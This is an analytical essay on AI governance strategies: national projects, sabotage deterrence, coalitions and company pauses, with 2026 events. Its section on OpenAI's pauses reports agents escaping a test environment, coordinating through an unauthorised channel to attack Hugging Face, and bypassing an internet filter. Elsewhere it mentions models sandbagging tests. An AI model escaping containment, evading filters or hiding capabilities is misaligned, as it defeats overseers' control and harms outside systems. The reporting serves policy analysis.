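Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divide the field more finely. Their nine visions vary in how much government is involved and in what way, how centralised AI development is, and how countries relate to one another over powerful AI. Two settings for each would give eight combinations and three would give 27, so the nine visions can't be an exhaustive grid, though they can cover the combinations that people take seriously.

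Delaney and colleagues rate each vision red, yellow or green for feasibility and for its effect on AI takeover, war and the concentration of power, and describe these ratings as subjective. The ratings may still have some influence, since *Unit 3* of a BlueDot course on AI governance lists the report as a reading under "Visions of Victory".

Rating feasibility fixes the main gap in the four-scenario table, but readers need to use it to weight the danger ratings rather than add it to them as a fourth danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if nothing changes. An ambitious plan would cut it to 5% but has only a 10% chance of adoption, while a modest plan would cut it to 20% and has a 60% chance. If a failed attempt leaves the risk unchanged, the overall risk is 27.5% with the ambitious plan (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30%) and 24% with the modest one, so the modest plan is the better choice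 despite its worse safety rating. That could change if the two plans didn't compete for the same money and attention, or if a failed attempt made the world safer or more dangerous.

The choice of which dangers to rate can also decide which strategy looks better. Delaney and colleagues rate three dangers, and misuse by terrorists or other malicious groups is not among them. In Barnett and Scher's ratings, the US National Project is better than Light-Touch on misuse but worse on war and lock-in, so a reader could reasonably prefer either. If the misuse ratings were removed, Light-Touch would be at least as good on everything that remained, even though no one's judgment of either scenario had changed.

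Delaney and colleagues connect the visions to cruxes, such as the pace of AI progress and how much AI will change relations between countries. A person's views on these cruxes influence which vision she prefers, and that preference informs her policy priorities.

This gives people who disagree about a policy something more basic to discuss. Suppose one adviser wants to increase the American lead in AI over China and another opposes it. They may find that the first expects whoever leads in AI to dominate the world, while the second expects AI to spread like electricity, greatly benefiting everyone and giving the first country to have it no lasting advantage. Evidence could in principle settle which expectation is right. The heat map can also help trace a disagreement to its source, but its two axes, timelines and alignment difficulty, are both technical, so two people could agree on both and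 still differ about the rivalry between countries.

### Outcomes with and without benefits

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts outcomes by what people achieve and what they give up. His first goal, Safety, is to avoid losing control of AI. His second, Benefits, is access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do. He sees the core of the alignment problem as the risk that pursuing Benefits will cause a failure of Safety.

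Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure" and achieving both a "victory". He also distinguishes three ways to reach victory, based on whether people build superintelligent AI agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world) and how far people can safely use them.

| | Safety only | Safety and Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding the problem:** nobody builds superintelligent agents | Costly non-failure | Victory through other means, such as narrower AI or enhanced human minds |
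| **Handling it:** people build them but can't safely use their main abilities | Costly non-failure | Victory, with other kinds of AI or human work filling the gaps |
| **Solving it:** people build them and can safely use their main abilities | Ruled out by definition | Victory |

A Halt belongs in the first row, probably as a costly non-failure unless less dangerous AI can supply most of the benefits. Strategic Advantage and Cooperative Development could both end in the third row, and the scheme doesn't distinguish between them because it leaves out who controls the technology. However, it shows the benefits lost under a moratorium more clearly than a table of dangers does.

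Carlsmith's "victory" is weaker than existential security and closer to a milestone than to an endgame. It doesn't have to be permanent or even last a few decades. One developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI built by somebody else was already at large. A totalitarian regime that controlled the superintelligence and used it badly would still count as having access to the Benefits. Carlsmith chose this definition because he thinks that trying to guarantee safety forever means trying to control the future too tightly, and because he mainly wants safe superintelligent help with the next steps, such as designing later AI systems and improving cooperation.

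A governance version of this scheme replaces Safety with Security, which means avoiding a catastrophic failure of governance, and Benefits with Progress, which means conditions that allow AI to do a lot of good. Its other criteria are whether people have built the capacity to govern AI and whether their rules constrain anyone. If there is Security without this capacity, people have only avoided the governance problem. If institutions exist but nobody obeys them, people have "addressed" the problem. If working institutions deliver both Security and Progress, people have made real progress on it.

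The difference between having institutions and having effective ones helps in judging the other schemes. Martin and colleagues treated safety institutes and summits as evidence that Cooperative Development was under way. Under the governance version, these would be evidence of capacity at most, until a developer changed its behaviour because of them.

But the definition of Security is seriously flawed, because it counts a catastrophe as a failure of governance only if the people who designed the rules didn't intend to allow the conduct that caused it. If a government knowingly permitted a very dangerous use of AI and millions died, Security would technically still hold. A theory of victory needs a standard based on outcomes, whatever the rules were meant to do.

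### Where the schemes correspond

Both the Convergence strategies and the four scenarios include a stop to dangerous development and a race by one country or alliance. They differ most clearly on defensive acceleration. Martin and colleagues place it under Cooperative Development, along with international rules and alignment standards. Barnett and Scher discuss it under Light-Touch and are pessimistic about it, because they expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against.

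That objection applies to both versions. Their other objections to Light-Touch, such as racing between companies and the lack of controls, don't count against a plan meant to reduce racing and add controls. None of their four scenarios has many developers under strong regulation, so their ratings can't show whether Cooperative Development would be safer than a Halt.

The table lists the closest matches. The nine visions of Delaney and colleagues cannot pair off with three strategies or four scenarios.

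| Scheme | Stopping development | One dominant power | Many developers | No counterpart among the Convergence strategies | Basis of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence, theories of victory | Moratorium | AI leviathan | Defensive acceleration | A leviathan created by agreement | Not rated |
| Convergence, strategies | Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Not applicable | Authors' judgement |
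| Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project | Light-Touch, in part | Threat of Sabotage | Authors' judgement |
| Delaney and colleagues | No one-to-one match | No one-to-one match | No one-to-one match | No one-to-one match | Authors' judgement, described as subjective |
| Carlsmith | Avoiding the problem | No separate class | No separate class | Handling the problem | Not rated |
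| Governance version of Carlsmith's scheme | Security without Progress | No separate class | No separate class | Institutions that constrain nobody | Not rated |

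## Exits secured by states and coalitions

Most plans in which a state secures the exit from the AI transition also involve other actors, and different actors can fill each of four roles. The initiator starts the plan. The builder develops the AI that the plan relies on. The enforcer stops anyone who would undo the result. The consenting parties are those who could make the plan fail by refusing to cooperate.

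In an American national project, for example, the government would be the initiator and the enforcer, but researchers from private companies would probably do most of the building. The consenting parties might include the Netherlands, because only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. Two people can agree that "the government should take charge of AI" when one wants the government to build superintelligence and the other wants it to stop everyone from building it.

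### Why professional norms are not enough

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and by the stage at which the rules apply.

| Stage | Professions and companies enforce | National governments enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research norms among scientists | Caps on the technology | International inspection |
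| Proliferation (spread to new actors) | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation regime, for example with export controls | International monopoly |
| Deployment | Voluntary best practice | Legal standards, such as the EU AI Act | International regulation |

The best-known case of enforcement below the level of the state followed a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Scientists there agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had suspended the research beforehand and resumed it under the new rules. Biologists who ignored the rules risked their standing among colleagues.

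Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that this kind of pressure is too weak for transformative AI. It requires consensus about what is acceptable and only restrains people who care about the profession's approval. It did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. It is weakest when the potential gain is large, because a company that expects enormous profits, or a state that expects to overtake its rivals, can tolerate some disapproval. Professional loyalties also hold up poorly when countries are in conflict. In 1914, many workers marched for international solidarity in May and for their emperor three months later. AI researchers' own Asilomar conference produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risk.

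All of this is about the enforcer. A company could still build the AI, or start a plan by asking governments for rules it could not impose on its competitors.

National laws are stronger, and they work fairly well for deployment. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, Americans bear most of the harm. They work less well for development, because a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind, and governments often exempt their own military programmes. For military AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore see only four potentially viable arrangements: a non-proliferation regime with agreed norms of use, intrusive monitoring of all countries, an international monopoly, and the de facto hegemony of one actor. Hegemony could arise unplanned, through economies of scale or a growing technological lead, or a country could pursue it deliberately through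 a national project.

### The national project

Barnett and Scher, who oppose such a project, base their description on earlier accounts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It comes down to four steps:

1. The government centralises AI development. It merges the leading companies' efforts or backs one of them, protects their models and research secrets from theft, and uses export controls to keep advanced chips from rivals.
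2. The project builds AI far more capable than human experts and uses it to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The government uses that advantage to block dangerous AI projects in other countries.
4. It sets the terms of the later order, including who may develop powerful AI and how other countries share in the benefits.

The usual precedents are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each cost the United States about half a percent of its GDP in the peak years, so a rich country could probably afford the first step.

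The case for the project is strongest if a hostile state is going to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. Restraint would then give that state the advantage, and an authoritarian government might use it to make its rule permanent and worldwide. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. A single project with a comfortable lead would also have time to stop and test its systems, which companies in a close race can't easily do. Even Barnett and Scher concede that a later halt might be easier to arrange if the country had fewer AI developers to coordinate.

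In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI: that very capable AI is feasible soon, that sole control of it confers a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They dispute the second and the fourth.

The second assumption is demanding because they adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The project has to turn better AI into enough military superiority to overcome nuclear weapons. If a rival could still retaliate after a first strike, the leader might be unable to dictate terms even with the best scientists and the fastest-growing economy in the world.

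The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical case. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it arguably gave the United States a decisive advantage for a short time, but the government did not use it to impose a new order. President Truman also misjudged how long the monopoly would last, insisting that the Soviet Union would "never" build its own bomb even though the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had argued convincingly that it soon would. A national project would need a lead and a fairly accurate estimate of how long it would last.

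### Is there a usable lead?

The best current measurements compare open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

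Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's four-month figure would give nearly eight months. The correction may be too large, since some private testers use outside providers whose versions of the open models may perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that standard comparisons use simple set-ups and leave out the coding tools that developers train their models to work with.

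These figures compare models that people can download with models that they can't, so they don't measure the American lead over China. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which led the open models in Epoch's cyber comparison. But a Chinese company could have a better closed model, and an American company could have a better model that it hasn't released.

The lag sets a rough limit on one kind of lead, because a rival government with enough chips can download and run the best open model. On the tests above, that would put it several months at most behind the best released model. The lag does not measure which country has more chips, and a country that can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over one that can run a thousand. It also does not show how the gap would change if American companies became more secretive. Secrecy could lengthen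 the gap if Chinese developers rely heavily on Western research, though a successful theft could close it in a day.

Directly measuring one state's lead over another would be even harder. Barnett and Scher point out that a developer can train a model to perform badly on tests, or to reveal its full abilities only to someone with a password. New capabilities may also appear faster than researchers can write tests for them.

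At the present pace of progress, a lead of a few months would be of little military use. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the sabotage strategy, therefore doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to produce their successors, could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

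Their reply requires the same lead to provide both time for caution and a dominant position, but time spent on caution reduces the leader's advantage. Suppose full automation makes AI research ten times faster, and the leader achieves it four months before its rival. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If it spends three of the four months checking that its AI is safe, it makes only 10 months' worth. The speed-up might also be much smaller, for instance if the research ran short of computing power.

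### Objections to the project

An openly declared bid for dominance would give rivals a strong reason to speed up. Supporters reply that rivals will race anyway, so holding back achieves nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and point out that a country's conduct affects what its opponent does. A key question is therefore how much China's plans depend on American behaviour. The Manhattan Project is a reason for caution, since fear of a German bomb helped start it and it continued after Germany had surrendered.

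A rival might also attack before the project succeeded, especially if it expected to be defenceless afterwards and had no reason to trust a promise of good behaviour. Supporters can answer that nuclear weapons would deter an attack, but deterrence would be weaker than usual because the rival would fear losing its own nuclear deterrent and have less to gain by waiting. Secrecy doesn't clearly help, because a rival that can't tell how close the project is to success may hold off, or may assume the worst and strike early.

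The project would also be a single point of failure, because there might be no comparable system to contain its AI if it were misaligned. However, having more projects creates more chances to fail. If any failure would be equally disastrous, a single project is safer than ten independent ones with a 1% risk each as long as its own risk is below their combined risk of about 10%. A careful project might stay below that threshold, though haste to beat China could push its risk above it.

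Finally, the people in charge could use the AI against their own citizens. Supporters would rely on courts, elected legislatures and rules requiring several people to approve any important use. These safeguards can themselves cause the project to fail. Barnett and Scher's list of ways the project could go wrong includes both an authoritarian seizure of power and a government so worried about abuse that it never uses the AI. The controls would have to let the government disable a foreign project but not the domestic opposition, even though much the same capabilities would serve for both.

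Barnett and Scher name seven kinds of failure, any one of which would keep the project from its goal. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, it would succeed about 48% of the time (0.9^7). Not every failure would be catastrophic. If AI research ran into a hardware limit, the country would have wasted a lot of money, but the world might be no worse off. War and misalignment would be catastrophic, so a supporter has to show that the alternatives carry more of those risks.

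### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the likelihood of an attack on such a project as a source of stability. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance. If the threat is believable, nobody makes the bid. The builders are the rival states or their companies, and each state is also an enforcer against the others. In its simplest form, the arrangement needs neither a treaty nor anyone's consent.

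The sabotage stops the project before it can produce a weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The saboteur doesn't need to survive a devastating strike, and the threat can work even if the victim never finds out who sabotaged the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy targets. Their data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. States could start with spying and limited cyberattacks and save physical strikes for a rival that ignored every warning.

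The threat depends on seeing what rivals are doing. According to Barnett and Scher, an AI project therefore has to be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. Better cybersecurity helps in nearly all of the nine visions that Delaney and colleagues compared, but it could undermine this strategy if it went too far. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

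Critics also worry about mistakes. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in capabilities could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to sabotage one another with or without a doctrine. They think agreed red lines, gradual escalation and regular communication would reduce the danger.

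This reply is only partly convincing. A doctrine may well make attacks more orderly, but Hendrycks and Khoja also expect sabotage to become more acceptable under international norms, which would make it easier for a government to act on a false alarm. Nobody has the evidence to say which effect would be larger.

The proposed red line is the intelligence recursion. David Abecassis objects that it could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if needed. They also defend some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and the threat seems to work although nobody knows exactly where the line is. A power grid failure is obvious, but the change from AI-assisted research to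 research done entirely by AI could be gradual and happen inside a company, so states would probably need inspections to tell whether even an imprecise line had been crossed.

A further objection is that sabotage may not deter a determined rival. If the worst outcome of racing is losing the AI programme, the rival loses nothing by trying, because giving up also means losing it. Suppose success is worth 100 units to the rival and sabotage stops it 90% of the time. Racing is then worth 10 units on average, while giving up is worth nothing. The threat deters only if racing also brings other losses averaging more than 10 units.

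Hendrycks and Khoja's answer identifies some of those drawbacks for the rival. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and by ignoring repeated warnings it would reveal its intentions and invite harsher measures. They add that sabotage is useful even if it only slows the rival down. That is true, but merely slowing the rival is not deterrence, and the other states would have to keep attacking.

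Even its supporters mostly present MAIM as a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will prevent a destabilising race "for some years" while states develop inspections and enforceable agreements. MAIM would probably become less reliable with time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halves every six months. If AI in general followed that trend, the requirement would fall about a thousandfold in five years. A project that now fills an enormous data centre might then fit in a building that satellites would not pick out. States would need a lasting agreement by then, but years of spying on and sabotaging one another may have made one harder to reach.

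### Three kinds of coalition

Several states can also act together. "An international coalition" can mean an allied bloc, a club open to any state that meets its conditions, or a near-universal regime. Each requires the consent of a very different set of countries.

| | Allied bloc | Open club | Near-universal regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Countries the founders already trust | Any country that meets the conditions | Every country, including all the major AI powers |
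| Builder | The members, perhaps jointly | The members, under common rules | The members within limits, or one international body |
| Enforcer | The leading members, mainly against outsiders | The members, by withholding markets or technology | An international agency or the major powers |
| Consenting parties | The members and their key suppliers | Enough large economies to make joining worthwhile | All the major powers |

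An allied bloc works like a national project run by several countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that no other power could catch up. This would end the race between the allies and make it harder for one government to misuse the AI. But China would see the bloc much as it would see an American project, and would have the same incentive to sabotage it.

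Blocs also tend to weaken as the threat they share recedes. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a strict committee known as CoCom. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement with more members replaced it. If a bloc's controls made AI seem less dangerous, support for those controls could fall.

An open club admits any country that accepts its rules. Civil aviation works partly like this, because the United States and other countries close their airspace to airlines that don't meet their safety standards. An AI club could offer its members chips, markets or access to advanced models. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such arrangements hold great promise for civilian AI but would not stop a military race, because a government that wants a decisive advantage won't give it up for better trade.

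Their own "NPT+" model, named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, combines a closed club with an open one. A few major powers keep the technology and agree on norms for its use. Everyone else gives it up and receives some of the benefits, perhaps by using the AI remotely. The major powers could accept this relatively easily because it preserves their position, and they can impose parts of it without the consent of the countries they exclude, as the United States has done with export controls on chips. They would also have to prevent their own companies from publishing dangerous models, because open models are only months behind closed ones and publication would soon give the excluded countries the technology.

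Whether NPT+ could be an endgame depends on whether its members would stop racing one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little, and they eventually agreed on limits. AI might reach a similar plateau if developers learned to build safe systems and had little to gain from riskier ones. If each improvement continued to offer a military advantage, the members would keep racing, and excluding everyone else would only reduce the number of competitors.

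A near-universal regime would cover the major powers as well. It could inspect their projects, though compliance would be hard to verify, or it could give one international body a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The model for a monopoly is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed international control of uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The plan failed, but its reasoning may apply to AI. A body that controls the supply of advanced chips mainly has to check that nobody else has too many, which avoids the recurring disputes inspectors would face over which training runs are permitted.

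States would worry that a rival might take over the monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building its data centres in a vulnerable location, so that any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if a rival did. This threat would protect an agreement, and the states could design the data centres to be easy to monitor and attack. Another possibility is a technical lock that allows a large training run only when several powers supply their keys.

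Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state to accept more restrictions while it is unsure whether it would win the race, because the restrictions would also protect it if it lost. As it becomes more confident of winning, it has less reason to agree. A government that starts a national project to gain a lead, intending to bargain for a universal regime later, may therefore no longer want one by the time it can negotiate it.

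## Exits secured by AI companies

A company can start a plan for leaving the period of high AI risk and build the AI that the plan relies on. Enforcing the plan is harder, because a company has no authority over its rivals. In the usual proposal, a well-intentioned company gets ahead of other developers, uses part of its lead to make its AI safer, and then changes what the others do, either with the safer AI or through its own influence.

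A company fully controls only how it uses its lead. The lead itself depends on how fast its rivals move and whether they copy or steal its work. To change what others do, the company has to persuade them, or persuade a government to compel them. It could try a pivotal act instead, such as disabling its rivals' hardware, but governments would probably treat that as an attack.

*Planning for extreme AI risks*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma. The plan ends at one of three outcomes: Magma automates AI development and safety work, so that its human researchers can retire; the leading developers agree to a long pause, for example of more than four months; or Magma willingly lets a rival overtake it. None of these outcomes is existential security, which Magma's AI or someone else would still have to achieve.

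### Greenblatt's five plans

Lead time is how long a developer could slow down before its nearest rival caught up. The developer can use each month of it only once. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, sorts plans by how much lead time they provide and how much political will they need. The table is based on an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) in an online bibliography.

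| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety investment and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a rapid handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | Getting useful research out of AI and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
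| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Building political will |

In a handoff, people turn over the remaining research and decisions to AI systems they hope are trustworthy. Under Plan C, the handoff could be "janky", meaning it might work but nobody would have had time to do it properly.

Each plan leaves time for much less work than the one before. With ten years, researchers could abandon a method that failed and try a different one. One to three years would probably allow one large programme. In two to nine months, a company could mostly just improve and test its existing methods, with AI doing much of the research. The Plan D team can't count on doing even that much, because its employer won't slow down for it.

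Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, and even 7% is a considerable risk. He nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which makes the leaders and staff of AI companies especially important.

This recommendation makes sense if Plan A is very unlikely. Moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk by 68 percentage points, but a campaign with a 1% chance of achieving that cuts the expected risk by only 0.68 points. An engineer who could reliably cut the risk by one point from inside a company would do more good. The comparison reverses once the campaign's chance of success reaches about 1.5%, so the recommendation depends on a political forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, has a later, positive counterpart by the same forecasters that is also called Plan A. Zvi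 Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names Greenblatt among the people involved.

### A four-month pause

A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could stop improving its AI for four months, work on safety, and then resume with two months of its lead left.

This reduces the risk only if the company really has a six-month lead. If the lead is three months, a less careful rival overtakes the company before the pause ends. Six months may be an overestimate, since the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open models suggests that the leading company's nearest rival is at most four months behind, at least among released models.

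The rival also has to keep to its old pace. It could double that pace by using AI for more of its research, and if it did so from the start of the pause, it would catch up in three months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

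The work done during the four months has to make the AI safer, and the company needs some way to tell whether it has. The company should also restrict its own use of its most capable model during the pause, because a misaligned model could do harm from inside the company even if it is not released.

Finally, the rival will reach the same capabilities two months after the company resumes, without having done the safety work. The figures below are invented and assume that the two companies' failures are independent.

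| What happens | Risk from the company's AI | Risk from the rival's AI | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, and the rival doesn't change | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Pause, and the rival doesn't change | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Pause, and the rival adopts the new safety methods | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| No pause, and the company uses its full lead to make the rival safer | 20% | 10% | 28% |

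The pause cuts the combined risk from 36% to 28% even if the rival learns nothing from it. But the risk would also be 28% without the pause if a six-month lead, but not a two-month lead, gave the company enough influence to halve the rival's risk. The combined risk is lowest if the company pauses and the rival copies its safety work, so a company that pauses should publish what it learns as soon as it safely can.

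### Anthropic's promise to pause

Events in 2026 tested how much restraint AI companies will show. They can be read optimistically, as evidence that companies can stop when they see danger, or more sceptically, as evidence that companies stop only as far as their competitors allow.

Anthropic was well known for promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its models outgrew its safeguards. The promise was in the original wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that Anthropic would need at each level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

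Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026). Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in Version 3.4 in July.

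*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, defends it. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that people easily got the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that if the promise had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so in the policy.

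The commenter is right that this was a large change. Anyone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the old promise now has a much weaker one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

A conditional promise to pause can still be better than an unconditional one at stopping a race. A rival that knows Anthropic will pause whatever happens can gain by carrying on, but if Anthropic will pause only when the rival does, the rival has a reason to pause too. For this to work, Anthropic would have to say exactly what it wanted from the rival, and each company would need a way to check on the other. "A significant lead" is too vague a condition, and Anthropic itself has to judge whether it has one while under commercial pressure to keep going.

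### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence for the optimistic reading comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) summarises METR's investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack.

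OpenAI then paused training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the pause covered other training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also dropped its plan to release Astra's successor that autumn. According to Exame, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the new model had done worse on safety tests.

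These decisions were expensive, and no law required them. But both pauses came after agents had escaped their restrictions. A company that reacts to incidents can handle dangers that first appear in a minor form, but it would be much less effective against an AI that behaved well until it could do serious damage. The August pause was also far shorter than the two to nine months of Plan C.

OpenAI later cited the September pause to argue for common standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the company said in November that such standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. This supports the sceptical reading, since OpenAI was in effect saying that it could not continue to accept this disadvantage alone.

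### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei called for a general slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in that attack might be able to take over much of the internet.

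Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

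Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Greenblatt's Plan B provides that much time, but it depends on the US government. Greenblatt expects a leading company to have much less.

Amodei expects companies to influence one another through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a bad tradeoff, because rivals copy the race to superintelligence along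 with safety practices he considers inadequate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's plan on the day the essay appeared by promising to let in outside evaluators as well. But by December, Mowshowitz was reporting that companies had admitted evaluators without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting Amodei set the pace, since Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

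On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Altman described it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

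The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, but embarrassment is weak pressure when the potential profits are so large. The president who signed the accord had also just refused to slow the race.

Anthropic went somewhat further in November, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to any incident, which makes it better evidence for the optimistic reading than OpenAI's pauses. Reuters reported that Anthropic used the time to move staff into safety and security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

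Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a new model arrived every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the cycle, compared with 50% to 75% for the wait Amodei recommended. Reuters saw the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race; Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

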